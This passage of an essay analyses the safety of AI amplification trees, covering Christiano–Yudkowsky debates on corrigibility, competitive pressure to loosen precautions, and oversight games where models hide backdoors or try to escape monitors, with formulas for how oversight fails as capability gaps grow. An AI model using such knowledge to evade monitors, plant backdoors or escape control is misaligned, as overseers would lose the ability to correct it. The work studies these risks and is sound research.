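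Retraining is even harder to fit into these analyses. Each round of amplification produces a new model whose alignment may differ, but Dworczak and Smolin treat the chance of alignment as fixed and known, and Fudenberg and Liang don't assign it a probability. If an aligned model had a 90 percent chance of staying aligned through each round, and a misaligned one never recovered, the chance of alignment after seven rounds would be about 48 percent. By then, Dworczak and Smolin's doctor, who used most of the AI's reports in the first round, should ignore all of them.

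## Does the demand for capability let malign components back in?

The designers in these economic models choose a limit and keep to it, but a city that runs a transit tree might not. Suppose the tree's nodes read only ten words at a time, never search for the best-scoring timetable and refuse questions about cable cars. If a neighbouring city gives the same job to an unrestricted model and has a better plan by the afternoon, the first city's engineers will want to loosen at least one of these restrictions.

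This worry can be written out as an argument:

1. Precautions leave a tree weaker than an unrestricted system built with similar resources.
2. The people who build the tree won't accept the difference.
3. They recover the lost ability by letting nodes read more or search harder, by consulting outside sources, or by adding trained parts that nobody can inspect.
4. Each of these changes can bring in a component that pursues some other goal.
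5. The tree that people actually use is therefore open to malign failures again.

Wei Dai and Yudkowsky raised most of this argument in 2018, in a debate with Christiano over whether his approach could work. Longer inputs can carry planted instructions, harder search can exploit mistakes in the score, an outside expert may be corrupt, and a trained part may have learned an unintended aim.

The argument fails if a precaution reduces capability so little that nobody wants to loosen it, if builders can safely recover the lost capability, for example by adding nodes, or if they accept the loss. The risk also depends on how far they loosen the limits. Raising the limit from 10 words to 12, which multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 40 at Saunders's rate for typical English, is much less risky than letting nodes read whole pages.

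### How much ability can a safer system give up?

Some precautions have much larger drawbacks than others. Ought's strict setting rejected more than half of the true claims, while Anthropic's newer classifiers have almost no drawbacks. If every precaution were like that, there would be little reason to loosen any of them, but those classifiers don't screen for hidden aims.

Christiano wanted the total overhead of safety to grow more slowly than the system's resource use, so that it becomes a shrinking share. For example, if the overhead were the square root of the system's resource use, it would add 1 percent to a system that uses 10,000 units and 0.1 percent to one that uses a million. A constant overhead of 100 percent or more would make him pessimistic, and he would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than the system's resource use. By that standard, the doubled computation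 in the 2018 trial would be a bad sign if it persisted at scale. Yudkowsky was more lenient and could accept a slowdown of around 20 to 1.

Wei Dai doubted that the tree could match its rivals' ability at all. People sometimes think about a problem for months before a solution occurs to them. They can't explain how they searched for it, so H couldn't split that search into subquestions. A system trained by reinforcement learning could pick up habits that are just as hard to explain through practice. Christiano answered that amplification could learn them too, using the method of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches a small part of the possibilities, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses that model to search further. He thought the hard part was to do this without introducing malign optimization.

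Wei Dai and Saunders tested this on a small example, the problem of finding a string of 0s and 1s that meets some condition. Each extra digit doubles the number of candidates. Suppose a model has learned to solve 20-digit problems quickly, and the next problem has 21 digits. The top node can ask one copy of the model to search the strings that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1. But the model may be fast because it learned that the first digit nearly always follows from a simple feature of the problem. Wei Dai pointed out that this shortcut doesn't help the copies, because the top node has already fixed the first digit. The top node also can't look inside the model to find the shortcut.

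Saunders suggested that the top node first ask which starting digit is more likely to lead to a solution. The model could learn to answer this using the shortcut, and the top node would then search the more likely half first. If the shortcut is right 95 percent of the time, the top node searches 1.05 halves on average instead of 1.5. Wei Dai replied that this works only for kinds of shortcuts that people already know how to ask about. Saunders conceded that there might be a range of problems that an unaligned system could solve and an aligned system built from the same kind of model could not. He thought this would stop mattering if the underlying models could get past that range.

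Christiano also narrowed what his method had to compete with. He wanted a safe equivalent for each powerful training technique, starting with reinforcement learning, but didn't promise to match everything else a rival might do, such as training directly on the work of human translators whose judgments might be corrupt. Wei Dai compared excluding such rivals to cheating, because they could be using Christiano's own method with larger pieces. He concluded that amplification could be aligned if it broke tasks down far enough, or state-of-the-art if it didn't, but not both. Christiano replied that anyone who learns from a corrupt source has the same problem, whether an AI copies the source or only consults it. His narrower goal is a fair definition of his project, but it doesn't help a city compete with a rival that has already trained on the translators.

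In a later discussion, Wei Dai raised a further problem with corrigible systems. They serve people's preferences as people currently understand them, such as a wish to gain resources and stay in control, but people may not recognise a valuable resource. A rival AI with a superhuman understanding of what will matter later would collect that resource first.

### Would builders accept the loss?

A builder that has the means to be cautious might still not be. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because cost, time or negligence can leave that capacity unused.

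In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the premise that builders won't accept being weaker than a rival. But in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. So a builder can also accept a loss, at least for a time, although OpenAI still has the model and the report doesn't show how long it will hold back the release. Both cases are indirect evidence, because neither company was deciding whether to loosen the limits on an amplification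 tree.

Wei Dai thought that a slightly safer technology could make the overall situation worse by encouraging builders to take risks. A version of amplification whose nodes read inputs of ordinary length looks plausibly safe, even if nobody has solved the problem of attacks or found a way to keep malign optimization out. Policymakers worried about war or economic competition might consider those problems too obscure to justify waiting for solutions. The same people might hold back if the only available systems were obviously dangerous.

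### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

The argument so far assumes that somebody chooses to loosen a limit. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that a tree could become very capable without letting in something malign, even if its builders kept every limit. He reasoned that nodes can apply their good intentions only to things they understand.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows written rules for handling symbols, and sends out fluent answers in Chinese. Searle used it to argue about whether a machine can understand anything. Yudkowsky's point was that if the room as a whole understands Chinese but the person inside doesn't, that person can't even use the room to order the meal they would like. Christiano had described a tree of people who each live for a single day and pass messages along, with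 no one seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the idea that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization inside a system. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no such optimization, combine them in ways that add ability but not this kind of optimization, and repeat.

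This moves the disagreement to whether people can split hard thinking into pieces that stay understandable. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. It uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the enormous table of them. Acceleration is a familiar example of a second derivative, but he knew of no simple metaphor for Hessian-free optimization that an engineer could build from. If each copy started the day knowing arithmetic and could understand algebra by the evening, when its time ran out, he couldn't see how the copies would invent the method unless they were blindly running the steps of some more intelligent program. In that case, their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did.

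Christiano suggested running the experiment with a different example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He believed amplification could do things that looked harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimization. He hoped the two of them could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those. Ought's film-review and programming experiments were tests of this general kind, but neither required a group to reach an idea that no member could understand.

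Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One commenter responded by making the concern about running unknown programs more precise. The commenter argued that meta-execution, in which nodes work on a text through pointers, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. One pointer could hold the program's data and another its current position. An input could then make the tree run a harmful program even though no node read anything that corrupted it. Many practical systems can run arbitrary programs though no one designed them to, and the commenter suspected that any tree able to answer general questions could too.

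Saunders added that with smaller inputs, the tree may be worse at noticing that it is running a harmful program, because each node sees less. Limiting inputs could therefore make each node more secure but the tree as a whole less secure. The limit might still be worthwhile if harmful programs are hard to find or rarely work, but nobody has estimated how often either is true.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. AlphaGo can keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagined a network that plays slightly better the longer it thinks, up to a limit. Training copies to reproduce its longer thinking would only bring them closer to that limit, because nothing outside the network would show whether its opinions were right. An amplification tree likewise has only its members' judgment to correct it. Christiano accepted that amplification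 can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky could believe this of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but he wasn't sure that copies with an IQ of 90 who each live for a day would ever invent the wheel.

### How exact does the imitation have to be?

Distillation raises a separate problem when the copy is inexact. Yudkowsky thought that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and he considered this the most interesting idea in the approach. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points is probably still safe, but one that merely passes for a person in conversation could differ in any way that a person can't detect, including by having a malign aim.

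He also argued that imitating someone closely is harder than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku takes less skill than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could closely imitate a person with an IQ of 90 thinking for a day would therefore already be very powerful. Its builders would need to trust it before they had a safe method for making trustworthy AI, so the demand for capability would bring in a possibly malign component at the first step.

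Christiano had once sketched a way round this. Builders would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hope that at least one was honest, and check people's actual answers wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that the checking might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, which is 56,000 years of work at 250 working days a year. Christiano thought clever mathematics could cut the number of samples to a few for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about training so many predictors, and agreed that a millionfold slowdown would rule the method out.

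Christiano's main reply was that the imitations don't have to be exact. He expected them to "mess up all over the place", and he wanted even a much less intelligent copy to be aligned. The builder would accept many benign failures at each node and rely on amplification to make up for them. This works only if inexact training produces mistakes without also producing aims, and Christiano agreed that exact imitation couldn't guarantee this in practice. He planned to rely instead on a stronger overseer that can see into the weaker model's reasoning, together with the search for worst-case failures. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

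Yudkowsky used a program that solves Rubik's cubes to illustrate what such an overseer would have to catch. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A careless team needs only to confirm that it works. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would add about two years to a careful team's work, giving a rival a large lead.

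### Does deference survive more ability?

A corrigible node might also become less corrigible as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky compared deference to a belief that 51 is prime. He thought a superintelligence could in principle hold that belief forever and reason well about everything else. But training would be very unlikely to produce such a system, because almost anything it learned about arithmetic would conflict with the belief (51 is 3 times 17). He expected deference to people with different aims to be similarly unstable. A person of ordinary intelligence might be taught to defer to aliens that eat babies, but he doubted that this deference would survive in a mind far more intelligent than any human.

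He was equally doubtful that deference could be passed on in small steps, with each generation building a slightly more intelligent one. Nobody builds an aeroplane by joining birds into platforms and then joining those into larger platforms. In his view, a team won't learn how to make a safe successor by repeating small steps, and if it already knows how, it can make one directly.

Christiano asked how agents could be combined without introducing new incorrigible optimization, and how much larger a model has to be to behave corrigibly on every input. He wasn't counting on deference learned in one situation to carry over to another. He agreed that a safe form of amplification could probably also be turned into a safe AI that works without amplification but needs a great deal of compute, and he took this as a reason to expect amplification to be hard. Repetition could still make the compute-heavy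 method practical, as it does for Go programs.

Christiano hoped that alignment would resemble cryptography. Writing a good encryption program takes a lot of work, but afterwards users can respond to faster computers by choosing longer keys. He put the chance that alignment would scale like this at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below one in ten. Even by Christiano's estimate, each new generation of AI might need fresh safety work, and builders in a hurry might be tempted to skip it.

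### Adding nodes instead of loosening limits

The most obvious safe way to recover capability is to add more nodes. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano gave the example of a node asking for the fastest way to make toast. It should also ask for the advantages and drawbacks of that method, so that whoever uses the answer can see what is given up for speed. If a node plans backwards from a goal and finds that one step is to stop a person from interfering, it should recognise that step as bad. These checks take extra questions, so he expected to need a larger tree for the same capability, but he hoped that the overhead for the distilled model would be small.

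If the checks add two subquestions at every node, each node asks five instead of three. With ten levels of splitting, the tree grows from 88,573 nodes to about 12.2 million, nearly 140 times as many. In training, however, builders run only one level at a time, so each example needs five model calls instead of three, an increase they could probably manage.

A larger tree also has more nodes that can turn malign. At the earlier rate of one in 100,000, it would contain about 122 malign nodes on average, compared with about one in the smaller tree. Majority voting among three copies at every node would cut the chance of any malign result to about 0.4 percent, but only if the copies failed independently. Extra nodes also help only with tasks that people can split, and nobody has settled whether Hessian-free optimization is one of them.

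### What happens when the model outgrows its overseer

Harder training and added parts can make the model stronger without making its overseer stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as this gap grows. They had language models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

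chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Here G is the guard's rating at the game and H is the Houdini's. If they are equal, the guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the guard wins 24 percent of the time, and at 400 points it wins 9 percent. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and fitted lines to show how a gain in general ability changes a model's skill in each role.

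The games differed considerably. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

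| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The result for Debate looks best, but its success rate levelled off at about 50 percent, which is what a judge would get by guessing.

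These estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, as repeated amplification does. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed. If general ability helps both sides equally, the formula becomes

success = 1 / (1 + 10^((gap / n − A) / 400))ⁿ

where n is the number of stages and A is the guard's head start, meaning how many points better the guard is at the game when both players have the same general ability. For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

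| Guard's head start | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Using more, smaller stages helps a little when checking is easier than cheating and hurts when it isn't. The head start matters far more. At larger gaps, though, more stages can help a lot. With a gap and a head start of 1,000 points each, one stage succeeds half the time and six stages succeed about 95 percent of the time.

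Precautions can therefore make oversight fail more often, an effect that the five-step argument leaves out. Suppose small inputs make the overseer 100 points weaker while the model it checks stays the same. With a head start of 800 points and a single stage, oversight then fails 15 percent of the time instead of 9, even though no precaution has been relaxed. If the model learns only by imitating the restricted tree, it should lose ability too, and the gap may not grow. The danger is greatest when the builders keep the restrictions on the overseer but restore the model's ability, for example by adding reinforcement learning.

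Backdoor Code also showed how honest mistakes can hold back harmful behaviour. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing a program that still passed its tests with the backdoor inside. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model's was no more likely to fool the guard than a weaker model's. Making a model more reliable at ordinary programming could therefore also make it more dangerous if it has a malign aim.

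The figures are rough. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive and had no aims of their own, and a model that role-plays an escape might not be able to escape in practice. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues studied single-stage games and calculated the multi-stage results by assuming that the stages are independent. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like, and newer models may not follow lines fitted to early 2025 models. The direction of the result matters more than the exact percentages, but even the direction depends on the game, because debaters and escaping AIs barely improved with general ability.

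### Measuring both failures together

No published experiment seems to have measured both benign and malign failures in the same amplification tree, with and without its precautions. The 2018 trial and Ought's film-review experiment included nothing malign. The MONA experiments recorded both cheating and useful work, but used a single overseer instead of a tree.

The oversight games come close to measuring malign failures, but their success rates don't show how often the guards would block honest work in ordinary use. An inspector that flagged every program would never miss a backdoor, but it would also block every honest program.
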